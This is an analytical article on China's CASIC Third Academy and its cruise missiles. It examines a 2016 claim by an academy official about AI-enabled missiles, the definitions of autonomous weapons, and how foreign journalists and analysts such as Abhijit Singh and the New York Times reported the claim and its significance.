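# CASIC's Third Academy and the Chinese claim of AI-enabled cruise missiles

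## What is the Third Academy, and what missiles does it build?

The Third Academy of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state-owned group and China's largest missile maker, designs and builds most of the country's cruise missiles, which are guided missiles that fly within the atmosphere under engine power for most of their path. In August 2016, Wang Changqing, director of the academy's General Design Department, told the state newspaper China Daily that the next generation would have a high level of artificial intelligence (Zhao 2016, *Nation's next generation of missiles to be highly flexible*). The National Interest's *Is China Getting Ready to Build Its Own Lethal Tomahawk Cruise Missiles?* has a longer quotation in which Wang promised missiles that commanders could control in real time, fire and forget, or give further tasks in mid-flight.

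### The academy and its institutes

Chinese missile work began in October 1956 with the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of Defence, whose first director, Qian Xuesen, had learned rocketry in the United States. The Soviet Union sent models and technical data for two anti-ship missiles in 1959, then withdrew its advisers in September 1960, and Chinese engineers went on copying and altering the Soviet designs without them. The Third Academy came out of this effort. *A Low-Visibility Force Multiplier* (Gormley, Erickson and Yuan, 2014), the main open-source study of the subject, gives its founding year as 1961, but an appendix describes Division Three of the Fifth Academy splitting off in January 1965 to form the "new Third Academy". The academy probably began as a branch in 1961 and became a separate body in 1965.

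CASIC is much younger than the Third Academy. It was formed in 1999, when the government reorganised its defence industries into large corporations, and the Third Academy is one of seven academies under it, each with its own speciality. Gormley and colleagues counted more than 13,000 employees at the academy, including some 2,000 researchers and senior engineers, in ten research institutes and two factories. Most of the cruise missile work takes place at Yungang, a south-western suburb of Beijing, where the academy has its headquarters and final assembly plant.

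The academy goes by several names in English-language sources. Its formal title translates as the China Haiying Electro-Mechanical Technology Academy, which analysts shorten to CHETA. *Haiying* is Chinese for "sea eagle". The Federation of American Scientists page *China Hai Yang Electro-Mechanical Technology*, last updated in April 2000, lists the same academy at the same site but spells the name slightly differently. The academy's own staff prefer "Hiwing". *Advantage Competition of Air and Space in Artificial Intelligence Era* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2020) gives the employer of its first author, Wang Changqing, as the "HIWING Technology Academy of CASIC". He is very probably the Wang Changqing whom China Daily interviewed.

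The academy's 3rd Department is responsible for each missile as a whole. When the navy, the air force or the missile force of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) orders a new weapon, the academy's management appears to pick a chief designer from this department, who then leads four to six specialists responsible for the engine, the guidance and the other subsystems. The department also does the early conceptual work on future missiles. It is almost certainly the "General Design Department" in the China Daily interview, because the two have the same function. If so, Wang was discussing a field in which his own staff drew up the plans, while also speaking for an organisation that sells missiles.

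Numbered institutes develop the subsystems. The 31st designs engines and opened in 1957, before the academy was founded. The 33rd develops navigation and flight control. The 35th makes radar and electro-optical seekers and the equipment that processes their images. A seeker is the sensor in a missile's nose that finds and tracks the target at the end of the flight. The 35th dates from 1986 and is in eastern Beijing, away from the main site. By 2014, the tasks of two further institutes, the 8357th and 8358th in Tianjin, included automatic target recognition, according to Gormley and colleagues. This is software that classifies what a sensor detects, for example telling a warship from a merchant ship. It is the part of the academy's older work closest to what most people would call AI.

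The 310th Institute collects and analyses information for the rest of the academy and builds nothing itself. FAS lists "advocacy papers on cruise missile systems" among its products. Its Chinese name corresponds to the Beijing Hiwing Scientific and Technological Information Institute, which matters for reading the 2016 interview. International Business Times' *China building modular next-generation cruise missiles using artificial intelligence* reports that an anonymous senior researcher at the Hiwing institute told China Daily that modular missiles were a promising approach. That researcher was a colleague of Wang's, so the endorsement should count for no more than Wang's own.

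American export controls affect the academy at least indirectly. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016), published a month after the interview, changed the licence requirements for twelve Chinese entities, including a "33 Institute" and a "35 Institute". The numbers match the academy's navigation and seeker institutes, but the list names them only by number, so the identification is an inference. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from owning shares in companies that the Defense Department had linked to the PLA, including CASIC, the academy's parent company. Neither measure shows which restrictions apply to the Third Academy by name today.

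### How a cruise missile finds its target

A cruise missile uses different equipment to reach the target area and to home in on the target. To reach the area, nearly every type relies on inertial navigation. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure each turn and change of speed, and a computer adds up the measurements to work out the missile's position. Small errors also add up, so the estimate becomes less accurate the longer the missile flies. A satellite receiver using the American GPS or China's Beidou system can correct these errors unless someone jams the signal.

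For that reason, land-attack missiles often carry a backup. In terrain contour matching, a radar altimeter measures the height of the ground passing below, and the computer looks for the same sequence of heights in a stored map. Close to the target, the missile can switch to scene matching, which compares a camera's picture with stored images of the area. Gormley and colleagues credit scene matching with an accuracy of about one metre in advanced missiles.

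The sea has no terrain contours to match, and the target moves, so an anti-ship missile flies by inertial navigation to the ship's expected position and only then switches on its seeker. The seeker is usually an active radar, which sends out pulses and homes on the echo, though some missiles use an infrared or television camera. Near the end of its flight, the missile drops to a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is about 30 km away. If the missile is flying at just under the speed of sound, the crew then has less than two minutes to respond.

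The farther an anti-ship missile flies, the larger the area it has to search, and the more likely that area is to contain a ship nobody meant to hit. At Mach 0.9, a missile takes about ten minutes to fly 180 km. A ship making 30 knots covers roughly 9 km in that time, so unless the missile receives new information during the flight, the ship may be anywhere in a circle 18 km across when the seeker starts to look. For a flight of 42 km, the circle is only about 4 km across.

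### Three prizewinning missiles

Three of the academy's weapons have won China's top science and technology prize: the YJ-8 in 1988, the CJ-10 in 2008 and, in January 2018, an anti-ship missile that the state has not named. These three cover most of the academy's modern history but leave out the YJ-83, which belongs in the same line and became the Chinese navy's standard anti-ship missile. The table includes it as well.

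| Missile | Target | Range | Speed | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ-8 | Ships | About 42 km | Mach 0.9 | Inertial, then active radar |
| YJ-83 | Ships | 180 km from a ship, 250 km from an aircraft | Mach 0.9 | Inertial, then active radar |
| CJ-10 | Land targets | More than 1,500 km | Subsonic | Inertial and satellite, with terrain matching and probably scene matching |

Nearly all of these figures are foreign estimates from the 2014 study and a shorter article by the same three analysts, *A Potent Vector* (Gormley, Erickson and Yuan, 2014). The analysts used only open sources and warn that the details call for caution, though they expect their larger findings to hold. The best-supported figure is the YJ-83's 180 km range, because the Chinese export company CPMIEC advertises the same range for the export version, the C-802A.

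Before the YJ-8, Chinese anti-ship missiles were liquid-fuelled descendants of the Soviet P-15 and weighed 2,500 to 3,000 kg. The YJ-8 weighed about 815 kg and used solid fuel. It strongly resembles the French Exocet and may draw heavily on its design. It entered service in 1987, a year before the prize, and the academy later made versions for aircraft and submarines.

The academy gave the YJ-83 a small turbojet in place of the older missile's rocket motor. It also replaced the bulky electronics with microprocessors and a more compact inertial unit. Gormley and colleagues attribute the longer range largely to the space freed by the smaller electronics. They write that the YJ-83 entered service in 1998–1999 and that virtually every major Chinese surface warship carried it by 2014. Most sources that give a range of 120 km are describing an earlier export model, the C-802, which the Chinese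 navy may never have used.

The CJ-10, which American analysts at first called the DH-10, is a land-attack missile with a range of 1,500 km. It needs an efficient turbofan engine and a way to navigate over varied ground, and China had help with both. Its shape suggests that it was derived from the Soviet Kh-55, six of which reached China from Ukraine in 2000. Preliminary research probably started in 1992, and flight tests followed in 2003 or 2004. Gormley and colleagues put its accuracy at about 10 metres and cite a 2010 Pentagon estimate of 200 to 500 missiles and 45 to 55 ground launchers.

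The CJ-10 also shows how little outsiders knew about the academy's work. According to the Washington Times, a 2005 report to the US Director of National Intelligence found that American agencies had failed to notice over a dozen advances in China's armed forces. One of these was a cruise missile with a long range, probably the CJ-10. Yet in 2000 the trade press had described a family of Chinese land-attack missiles called Hong Niao. Gormley and colleagues think that family never existed, while other analysts think the CJ-10 belongs to it. Neither a lack of public reports nor a confident press report is therefore strong evidence of what the academy has.

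The missile honoured in 2018 could be the YJ-12 or the YJ-18, but this is only a reasonable guess. Gormley and colleagues wrote in 2014 that China was testing both of these supersonic anti-ship missiles.

### What the missiles could already do without a human

By 2014 the academy's missiles could do a great deal without human help after launch. CPMIEC advertises the C-802A as "fire and forget", meaning it needs no guidance from its operator after launch. The crew can program up to four attack paths with up to three turning points each. The missile then flies the route, holds its height over the water, turns on its radar, picks up a target and steers into it. The CJ-10 can fly for well over an hour without anyone correcting its course. If it uses scene matching, as analysts believe, it also performs a simple kind of automatic recognition, though of a fixed place that planners have photographed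 beforehand.

Other missiles from the academy kept a person involved. The YJ-63, an air-launched land-attack missile that reportedly entered service in 2004, sends pictures from its camera back to the bomber, where an operator can steer it onto the target. Gormley and colleagues name two more air-launched missiles, the YJ-83KH and the KD-88, that send back camera data over some form of command link. According to one source in the longer study, an improved YJ-83 can also receive new targeting data in flight.

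Together, these missiles come fairly close to matching Wang's three promises. The YJ-63 had real-time control, and the C-802A was fire-and-forget. The reported updates to the YJ-83 come close to adding tasks in flight, although correcting a target's position is a smaller change than assigning a new target. No single missile seems to have offered all three capabilities. Combining them in one weapon would have been a real engineering advance, but it would not by itself have required artificial intelligence.

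The published accounts do not credit any of these missiles with the ability to judge what its seeker has found. A simple radar seeker responds to any strong echo in roughly the right place, including one from a freighter. In July 2006 the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired two C-802-type missiles off the coast of Lebanon. One struck an Israeli corvette and killed four sailors, and the other hit an Egyptian merchant ship about 60 km out to sea. By some accounts those missiles carried Iranian seekers, so the episode does not test the academy's own electronics, but it illustrates the problem that automatic target recognition is meant to solve. The Tianjin institutes were working on such software by 2014, though Gormley and colleagues do not connect it with any anti-ship missile then in service.

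The PLA did own a weapon that searched for targets by itself, but it was an import, the Harpy drone, of which China acquired 100 from Israel in 2001. A Harpy can circle over a battlefield for up to two hours, and when it detects a radar of a type on its programmed list, it dives into the antenna. It finds the radar by the signal the radar emits, and a merchant ship or a warship with its transmitters off emits no such signal.

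## What did Wang Changqing say in 2016, and what could it mean?

Wang Changqing gave the interview on Thursday 18 August 2016, on the sidelines of the Hiwing Forum in Beijing. The forum shared its name with the academy and dealt with artificial intelligence and unmanned equipment, so AI was an obvious topic. Zhao's article appeared in English the next morning. No Chinese transcript seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check which Chinese words were translated as "artificial intelligence" and "automation".

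### What Wang claimed

Most of the conversation was about modular design. Wang argued that future combat would require cost-efficient and flexible weapons, and that missiles built from interchangeable parts would be both. The academy planned a "plug and play" approach, in which commanders would assemble a missile to suit the combat conditions and their own requirements.

Wang then said the future missiles would have "a very high level of artificial intelligence and automation". Commanders could control them in real time, fire and forget them, or "add more tasks to in-flight missiles". Wang also told the newspaper that Chinese engineers had studied AI in missiles for many years and led the world in the field. The Russian broadcaster RT pointed out the same day, in *AI cruise control* (2016), that he gave no evidence for that lead.

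Wang Changqing was the only person Zhao quoted on AI. The two other people quoted in the article discussed only modular design. The anonymous researcher from the Hiwing information institute expected it to bring savings in development and storage, but warned about technological complexity and production costs. Wang Ya'nan, editor-in-chief of the magazine Aerospace Knowledge, thought a modular missile could vary its destructive power, flight mode and range, and so hit targets on land or at sea. But engineers would have to make sure it could be assembled very quickly, or the best moment to attack would pass.

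Wang spoke of the missiles only in the future tense. He did not name a missile, give a date for one, or mention a test, sensor or algorithm. In his sentence about the three modes, commanders control the missiles and add the tasks. He did not promise that the missiles would choose their own targets, although the Australian trade site PACE Today credited them with that ability.

### Modular missiles and the Flexis concept

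"Modular" can mean two things. A factory can build a family of missiles around common parts, as Russia does with the Kalibr, which The National Interest offered as a comparison. Or a crew can assemble each missile from stored parts near the fighting. Wang Changqing's talk of commanders who "tailor-make" missiles points to assembly in the field, and Wang Ya'nan's worry about time makes little sense if the missiles are assembled in a factory.

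Zhao compared the plan with the CVW102 Flexis, a concept the European missile maker MBDA showed at the 2015 Paris Air Show. MBDA's announcement, in EDR Magazine's *MBDA's vision for a quantum leap in air power projections* (2015), describes an architecture "for 2035 and beyond" and uses carrier strike as its example. According to Defense Update's *FelxIS* (the site's spelling), the missiles come in standard diameters and share a flight control system, and a contactless interface connects the seeker bay at the front to a bank of processors in the middle. A user would stock components instead of whole missiles. Defence24's *Paris Air Show 2015* (2015) adds that versions built on a single fuselage could attack targets on land, at sea and in the air.

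Zhao took the description of Flexis from a report by the Hiwing information institute, so the academy's analysts had already studied the European design. Like MBDA, the anonymous researcher used an aircraft carrier as an example. Wang may well have had Flexis in mind, though Zhao does not quote him on it. If he did, he was talking about a kind of weapon that MBDA, one of the world's most experienced missile makers, placed twenty years away.

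Modular design has some bearing on AI. Defense Update notes that owners could replace the electronics as they improve while keeping the propulsion units for their full shelf life. Processors and recognition software age much faster than rocket motors, so a navy could update old missiles without buying new ones. Modular missiles also need more testing. With four seekers, three warheads and two engines, a crew could in principle build 24 different missiles. A new warhead or engine changes the weight and balance, so the flight control software needs the right settings for each combination, and engineers have to check them all. The researcher's warning about complexity probably referred to such problems.

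### How the interview reached Chinese readers

The Chinese-language version came through Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Its first short report, *New Chinese Cruise Missiles to Have 'High Level of Artificial Intelligence'* (2016), quoted Wang correctly on the three modes but widened his claim of a world lead from AI in missiles to AI in general. A longer Sputnik article, *Secrets Behind New Chinese Cruise Missiles Revealed* (2016), was less accurate. In its version of the quotation, commanders "monitor" the missiles instead of controlling them, and "automated real time navigation" replaces fire-and-forget. Sputnik also attributed to Wang a promise of cheaper ammunition purchases. In China Daily, he had said only that future combat would need cost-efficient weapons, and it was the anonymous researcher who had mentioned savings.

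Huanqiu, the website of the state tabloid Global Times, published a Chinese report on 20 August, crediting Sputnik. Huanqiu's *中国巡航导弹将用模块化设计 能有效降低成本* (2016) changes "fire-and-forget" to an "automatic guidance mode" and the "very high" level of AI to "fairly high". The savings are now in the headline, which translates as "Chinese cruise missiles will use modular design, which can effectively cut costs". A Chinese news site was thus translating a Chinese official's words from a Russian agency's version of an English article, probably because its editors had no Chinese text to copy. No other statement from that year by an academy official on AI in missiles seems to have surfaced, so the public claim rests on a single conversation with one newspaper.

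Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, takes the use of English as a sign that the message was intended for a Western audience. That is plausible, since China Daily is an English-language paper with many foreign readers. But it is little evidence of whether the claim was true, because the academy would have had reasons to advertise whether or not it had a real lead.

Kania's study quotes Wang as promising a high level of "AI and autonomy", where China Daily printed "automation". "Autonomy" is a larger claim than the one Wang made, because it suggests that the missile can decide for itself what to do, whereas an automatic missile carries out steps that its designers fixed in advance.

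### What the three modes require

For real-time control, the missile has to send back sensor data, and the operator's commands have to reach it quickly despite jamming. Distance is a serious obstacle because the radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines and the earth curves. A missile 10 m above the sea loses contact with a ship's antenna 30 m up at roughly 36 km. A relay aircraft at 10,000 m could maintain contact out to about 425 km, and beyond that the operator needs a second relay or a satellite. None of this requires AI, because the operator recognises the target in the video, as the bomber crew does with the academy's YJ-63.

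In fire-and-forget mode, the missile must carry everything it needs at launch: a navigation system, a seeker and instructions about where to search. The C-802A already worked this way, and its exporter didn't advertise any AI in it. Yet AI could make the most difference in this mode, because after launch nobody can notice that the seeker has picked up the wrong ship.

Adding tasks in flight, or in-flight retasking, means sending the missile a new target or task by data link after launch. The link can be slow, since new coordinates fit into a short message. The missile's computer does more of the work. It must check the remaining fuel, plan a new route and, for a land target, find the right maps and images in its memory. Conventional route-planning software can do all this. By 2023 the industry regarded retargeting as ordinary. Jennings (2023), reporting for Janes from the Paris Air Show,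 paraphrases MBDA's Paul Houot as saying that it was a main focus of existing network-enabled weapons. Houot was promoting a more advanced concept and had a reason to understate what existing weapons could do, but he is unlikely to have made up this capability.

AI would be relevant if "more tasks" meant something broader than new coordinates, such as an order to search a valley for a mobile launcher and attack it. Wang did not say what kind of task he meant.

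A missile that combines all three modes also needs a way to respond if jamming cuts the link mid-flight. A fixed rule would be enough, such as continuing to the last target received or diving into the sea. Assessing whether the old order still made sense would require something closer to the AI that Wang advertised.

### From following a route to choosing a target

"A very high level" of AI has no agreed measure, so it is more useful to ask how much the missile decides on its own between launch and impact.

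| Step | What the missile does by itself | What people have already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route | Keeps to a programmed path and corrects its position | The path and the aim point |
| Homing on a contact | Turns on its seeker and steers towards an echo in the expected area | Where to look, but not how to tell ships apart |
| Recognising an assigned target | Compares each contact with a stored description and rejects those that do not fit | Which ship or building to hit |
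| Choosing among targets | Finds several possible targets and attacks one | Only the area and the kinds of target |

The later steps matter because the target moves. A ship that can cover 9 km during a missile's 180 km flight may be anywhere in a circle of about 260 square km when the seeker starts searching. This assumes the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch. If their information was ten minutes old, the radius doubles and the area exceeds 1,000 square km.

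Suppose the target is a destroyer, and a container ship and a trawler are also inside the circle. A seeker that homes on the strongest echo may well steer the missile toward the container ship, which is larger and has high, flat sides. Recognition software would compare each echo with stored features of the destroyer, such as its length and the position of its masts. It would then reject the other two vessels and guide the missile to the target a person had chosen.

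The software has to be very accurate, because in busy water there are many ships it could mistake for the target. If it mistakes one merchant ship in twenty for the destroyer, and ten merchant ships are in the circle, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent, though similar ships would probably cause similar mistakes. The academy was working on recognition when Wang spoke. According to Kania, its 35th Institute, which makes the seekers, had begun research on recognising targets with deep learning in 2015.

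Better communications would reduce the need for such software. If the missile received the destroyer's position one minute before the seeker turned on, the circle would shrink to less than 3 square km and probably contain only one ship. Retasking and recognition are therefore partly substitutes, and an engineer might want good recognition mainly for when jamming blocks the updates.

A second destroyer of the same class inside the original circle would also fit the stored description. If the crew wanted to hit a particular ship, any rule for breaking the tie, such as "take the nearer", may pick one that nobody meant to attack. If the crew had approved an attack on either ship, they made the decision about the pair, and the missile only picks between them. Under a wider order to attack "any warship in this area", the missile chooses among targets that the crew may not have known were there.

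The recognition software could be identical in all these cases, with only the narrowness of the target description changing. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a missile is recognizing a target or selecting one, since the difference depends on the orders as much as on the machine. Kania makes the related point that an unmanned weapon's appearance does not show how far it depends on remote control. Wang said nothing about the orders, so he could have been describing any of these arrangements.

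### Three definitions

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that governments have not agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Whether Wang's missiles would count depends on whose definition applies.

The American definition depends on whether a human selects the target. Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and in force when Wang spoke, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. The directive classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator has selected the target and the crew's tactics make it likely that nothing else will be within the seeker's reach. That is a reasonable expectation for a short flight over empty water, but it is much harder to meet in 260 square km of busy sea. The directive's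 term for hitting the container ship is an "unintended engagement", which it defines, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, as damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets".

All three of Wang's modes can stay on the semi-autonomous side of this line, and his missile would cross it only if it chose among targets. The test does not depend on AI, and the Harpy drone, which looks for any radar on its list, would seem to qualify as autonomous without it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

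The definition may change. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

In China the more usual term is "AI weapon" or "intelligentized weapon", from *zhinenghua*. The PLA's official 2011 dictionary, in Kania's translation, defines an AI weapon as one that "utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". A missile that used AI to tell its assigned destroyer from a freighter would probably meet this definition, even though a person had chosen the destroyer. The Harpy probably would not, because matching a signal to a list hardly amounts to AI. Of the three definitions, the PLA's is closest to Wang's language, and a missile with the features he promised could plausibly meet it. Writing in 2020,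 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded any weapon that fully met it.

China offered a much narrower definition to the United Nations in April 2018, at a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate, whatever the conditions or targets.
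- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

Of the criteria that define the weapons China proposed to ban, Wang's missile would meet lethality and very little else. Real-time control would keep a human in control of it. A fire-and-forget missile without a data link may well be impossible to recall, but one that accepts new tasks in flight could presumably also accept an order to abort. Good target recognition makes a weapon less indiscriminate, and a missile that flies once has little opportunity to learn. The academy could therefore build everything Wang described, and a good deal more, without building a weapon covered by China's proposed ban.

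Kania thinks this was the purpose, because the government wanted to appear to support a ban while it went on developing autonomous weapons. She points out that no military seems to want a weapon that nobody can stop. The definition fits her reading but does not prove the motive. In October 2019 the Chinese delegation went further and called for a legally binding agreement on "fully-autonomous lethal weapons", again with no sign that it would affect ordinary missiles.

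In a July 2022 working paper, China made its position clearer. It kept the five characteristics for "unacceptable" weapons and added an "acceptable" class, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans remain in control and can suspend the weapon at any time. A cruise missile that chose among targets by itself could belong to the acceptable class while its data link worked, but it would be much harder to classify if the link were jammed.

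## How did foreign journalists and analysts read the claim?

Most foreign reporters had no source except Zhao's English article, and the news agencies followed it closely. Reuters' *China eyes artificial intelligence for new cruise missiles*, published from Beijing on 19 August 2016, the same day as the China Daily article, quotes Wang on the three modes almost word for word. Zhao had reported that Chinese engineers were "leading the world" in AI for missiles, but Reuters softened this to "a global leader" and noted that Wang had said so "without elaborating".

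Reuters also added political background missing from Zhao's article. It said President Xi Jinping's military modernisation had "rattled China's neighbours", several of which had territorial disputes with Beijing. Within weeks, a prominent sceptic had attributed the announcement to those disputes.

### How "choose targets" entered the story

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran the Reuters story under a new headline, *China eyes artificial intelligence for 'fire-and-forget' cruise missiles*. The headline emphasised fire-and-forget, the least novel of the three modes, which the academy's C-802A already had. The newspaper's version also calls CASIC the main contractor for China's space programme. That description fits a different state company with a similar name, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation.

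Other outlets conflated two of Wang's points. In Zhao's opening sentence, modular design allows the missiles to be tailor-made, and AI is a separate feature. Press Trust of India's *China developing next-gen flexible missile based on AI* attributes the tailoring to AI, and International Business Times made the same mistake. An editor could easily make this mistake when shortening a long sentence, but it misstates AI's role, since a crew doesn't need AI to fit a different warhead.

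The trade press introduced the idea that the missiles would pick their own targets. PACE Today's *Chinese cruise missiles to feature artificial intelligence* opens by stating as fact, without attribution, that the new missiles will "guide themselves in flight and choose targets". Wang's own words appear further down and do not include this claim. The writer probably inferred it by combining "fire-and-forget" with "artificial intelligence".

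Abhijit Singh, a sceptic, gave a milder version in *Is China hyping its 'intelligent' cruise missile capability?* (2016), published on 5 September on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's blog. Singh, a former Indian military officer, analysed naval weapons at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. Summarising the Chinese report, he wrote that China's industry was working on built-in intelligence that would help missiles "seek out targets in combat". Those words are not in Zhao's article either, though they are vague enough to describe any missile with a seeker.

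Early the next year, Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence giving weapons greater autonomy* cited Singh's summary but went further, saying China Daily had reported that AI would give the missiles "new autonomous targeting capabilities". It also called them anti-ship missiles, although Wang had not said what they would attack. An American reader who knew the interview only from this article would have thought a Chinese official had announced an autonomous weapon.

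### The Tomahawk comparison

Dave Majumdar, defence editor of The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, took the interview as a sign that Chinese designers hoped to match many of the capabilities of the US Navy's existing Block IV Tomahawk, "including the ability to retarget in-flight".

The Tomahawk is the US Navy's main land-attack cruise missile. The Block IV version, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets a controller switch the missile to one of 15 alternative targets stored before launch or send it new coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area while it waits for orders and send back a picture from its camera.

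Wang's three modes closely match this description. The link gives a commander some control during the flight, a Block IV that receives no new orders flies on to its original target, and retargeting is a way of adding a task. The Americans achieved all of this without advertising any artificial intelligence. Majumdar quotes Wang's sentence about AI but says no more about AI in the missile. Of the foreign readings, his assumes the least about what Wang meant. It is also hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that China led the world, because it describes China as hoping to catch up with a missile that was already twelve years old.

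Majumdar's conclusions are harder to support. He begins by writing that the Chinese missiles "could match many" of the Tomahawk's features, but ends by writing that they seem "likely to match or exceed" the latest version. He concludes that the Pentagon must pay for new defences, develop a successor to the Tomahawk and press ahead with the Third Offset, its plan to keep a military lead through AI and robotics. Wang had given no range, accuracy or date that would justify "exceed". Majumdar's other evidence is China's record with earlier missiles, including the DH-10 (the academy's CJ-10), which he compares with older Tomahawks. That record is a fair reason to expect a better Chinese cruise missile at some point, but it has no bearing on whether the missile would use AI.

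### An answer to LRASM?

The claim reached a much larger audience on 3 February 2017, when the New York Times published *China's Intelligent Weaponry Gets Smarter* (Markoff and Rosenberg, 2017). Markoff and Rosenberg wrote that China had begun work on a cruise missile with advanced AI, and that it "appears to be a response" to the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM).

LRASM is a Lockheed Martin missile that the US Navy then expected to deploy in 2018, mainly to replace the older Harpoon. Singh describes it in some detail in the Observer Research Foundation's *Naval missile systems and the limits of artificial intelligence*. The launching ship guides the missile at first and satellites guide it later, but it can continue without GPS. It flies through a series of waypoints and steers around land, merchant ships and known threats. If its sensors detect an enemy warship that is not on its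 target list, it skips any waypoint within range of that ship's weapons. Near the target, it drops to just above the waves and autonomously selects where on the ship to strike.

Sources disagree on whether LRASM selects its targets. Singh says it does not, because human operators tell the missile what to hit and supply "a continuous stream of data". He compares the missile to an assassin, with somebody else as the mastermind. DSIAC's *Anti-ship Cruise Missile Tracks Target's Radar Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news item republished by a US Defense Department information centre, describes a missile designed "to search for and find enemy ships" and destroy them using onboard AI. Markoff and Rosenberg report the Pentagon's intermediate position, that people choose the targets and the missile uses AI to avoid defences and "make final targeting decisions". As with Wang's missiles, the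 answer depends on how narrowly the orders describe the target, so all three descriptions could be true of the same weapon on different missions.

Singh's "continuous stream of data" is the weakest part of his answer. The US Navy wanted LRASM for places where an enemy jams signals, and once jamming cuts the stream, the missile has only its list and its own sensors. Singh comes close to conceding this when he writes that CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, limits autonomous attacks to cases where jamming has made communication with human commanders impossible.

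Apart from the resemblance, Markoff and Rosenberg offer no evidence that China was responding to LRASM. Wang did not mention LRASM, and the only foreign missile in Zhao's article is the European Flexis. The LRASM programme began in 2009, whereas CASIC's interest in "missile intelligentization" goes back to the early 2000s, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The academy's work on intelligent missiles therefore cannot have started as an answer to LRASM, though a particular design might still have been one. Wang's interview was vague enough for Majumdar to compare the weapon he described with a land-attack missile and for the New York Times to compare it with an anti-ship missile.

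Markoff and Rosenberg used the missile to support a broader argument, that the United States "no longer has a strategic monopoly" on artificial intelligence. Most of their evidence concerned commercial AI. Baidu had matched human accuracy in recognising Chinese speech, by its own account two years before Microsoft did so in English. It had also just hired a senior Microsoft AI specialist. Tencent had opened an AI laboratory, and a start-up founded by Intel's former China laboratory director had built a self-driving car in nine months. These examples are good evidence that Chinese companies had become strong in AI. The cruise missile was the only Chinese weapon in the article, and the only evidence given for it was Wang's statement.

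The article is cautious in places. Markoff and Rosenberg wrote of indications that China had "only recently begun" to make AI a military priority, and they quoted Singh's view that it was "nowhere close to matching the U.S." But they also described a planned weapon as if it already existed. After reporting that development had begun, they introduced John Arquilla, a strategist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, as commenting on "the new Chinese weapon". Arquilla thought it suited a strategy of using many small, missile-armed ships against an enemy with large ones such as aircraft carriers. He credited it with "a little bit of automation", a more modest description than Wang's.

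Three days later, The China Project's *Artificial intelligence for missiles* (2017), a daily news summary, repeated the argument without its caution. It said that the United States had lost its monopoly on technology such as missiles that "avoid defenses and make targeting decisions semi-autonomously". In the New York Times, this was the Pentagon's description of LRASM, an American missile. The summary didn't name LRASM, so readers would naturally assume that China had such missiles too.

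### The sceptical case

Singh argued against the claim in several outlets in autumn 2016. The National Interest published a version of his text from The Strategist, and a reposted copy with the same opening paragraph names him as the author (Singh, 2016, *Is China's New Cruise Missile All Hype?*). He also wrote *Is China Really Building Missiles With Artificial Intelligence?* for The Diplomat, and his piece for the Observer Research Foundation repeats whole passages of the Strategist text. Since the New York Times and Defense One also quoted him, a reader could easily have seen the sceptical view in six outlets without noticing that it came from Singh each time.

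His best and simplest argument is that Chinese sources had not explained what a tailor-made missile with a high level of AI meant, and that the PLA had kept silent. This is correct, and it counts equally against the people who took the announcement as a threat. But it shows only that the claim was unproven, since a ministry or company with a working secret weapon would have been just as unlikely to publish the details.

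Singh also distinguished between the technical and ordinary meanings of AI. In the technical sense, he argued, it covers any onboard intelligence that takes over routine tasks and frees people for harder ones. In ordinary use, people mean a weapon that makes targeting decisions. He described this as the difference between "how to target" and "who to target", and observed that guided missiles have handled the "how" for some time. His distinction fits the interview well, because Wang promised nothing about missiles deciding who to target.

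But automatic target recognition falls between the two, because a person has decided whom to attack but the missile still has to find the target ship among others. Singh treated everything short of choosing an enemy as old technology, and so overlooked the advance that Wang most likely had in mind.

He then argued that navies would not accept a missile that chose its own target. Firing on a ship is an act of war, he reasoned, so the captain and command team must judge the threat and make the decision themselves. This is a persuasive description of how warships operate, but it covers only the launch. A captain can decide to fire at a group of ships and let the missile pick one of them without the command team losing its authority over the launch. Singh also wrote about "maritime forces" in general and cited no Chinese officer or document. The PLA may well share the caution of other navies,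 but he did not show that it does.

Singh concluded from this that both the United States and China "appear to have desisted" from developing missiles with AI. That holds only under his narrow definition. The Americans were testing LRASM at the time, and the Chinese research that Kania describes had been running for more than a decade. Singh credited China with pursuing modular cruise missiles that could change target in flight "like Block IV Tomahawks", and contrasted this with its silence about "real AI". He seems to have treated the modular missiles and the AI missiles as separate projects, although both descriptions come from Wang's one conversation with China Daily.

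Singh also objected on legal grounds. An attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from civilians and not cause excessive harm, and he doubted that any AI system could make these judgements. (He attributes the rules to the Geneva Convention of 1949, but the treaty text on distinction and proportionality dates mainly from a 1977 protocol.) His doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it would apply to a missile that decided whether and whom to attack, and Wang had not described such a missile.

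Singh saw the interview as part of a "relentless propaganda campaign" that also included reports of air patrols and new island-building. It came five weeks after an international tribunal in The Hague rejected China's historical claims to most of the South China Sea on 12 July 2016. Singh thought China needed its neighbours to believe that it would fight if pushed, and that talk of intelligent missiles would help to persuade them.

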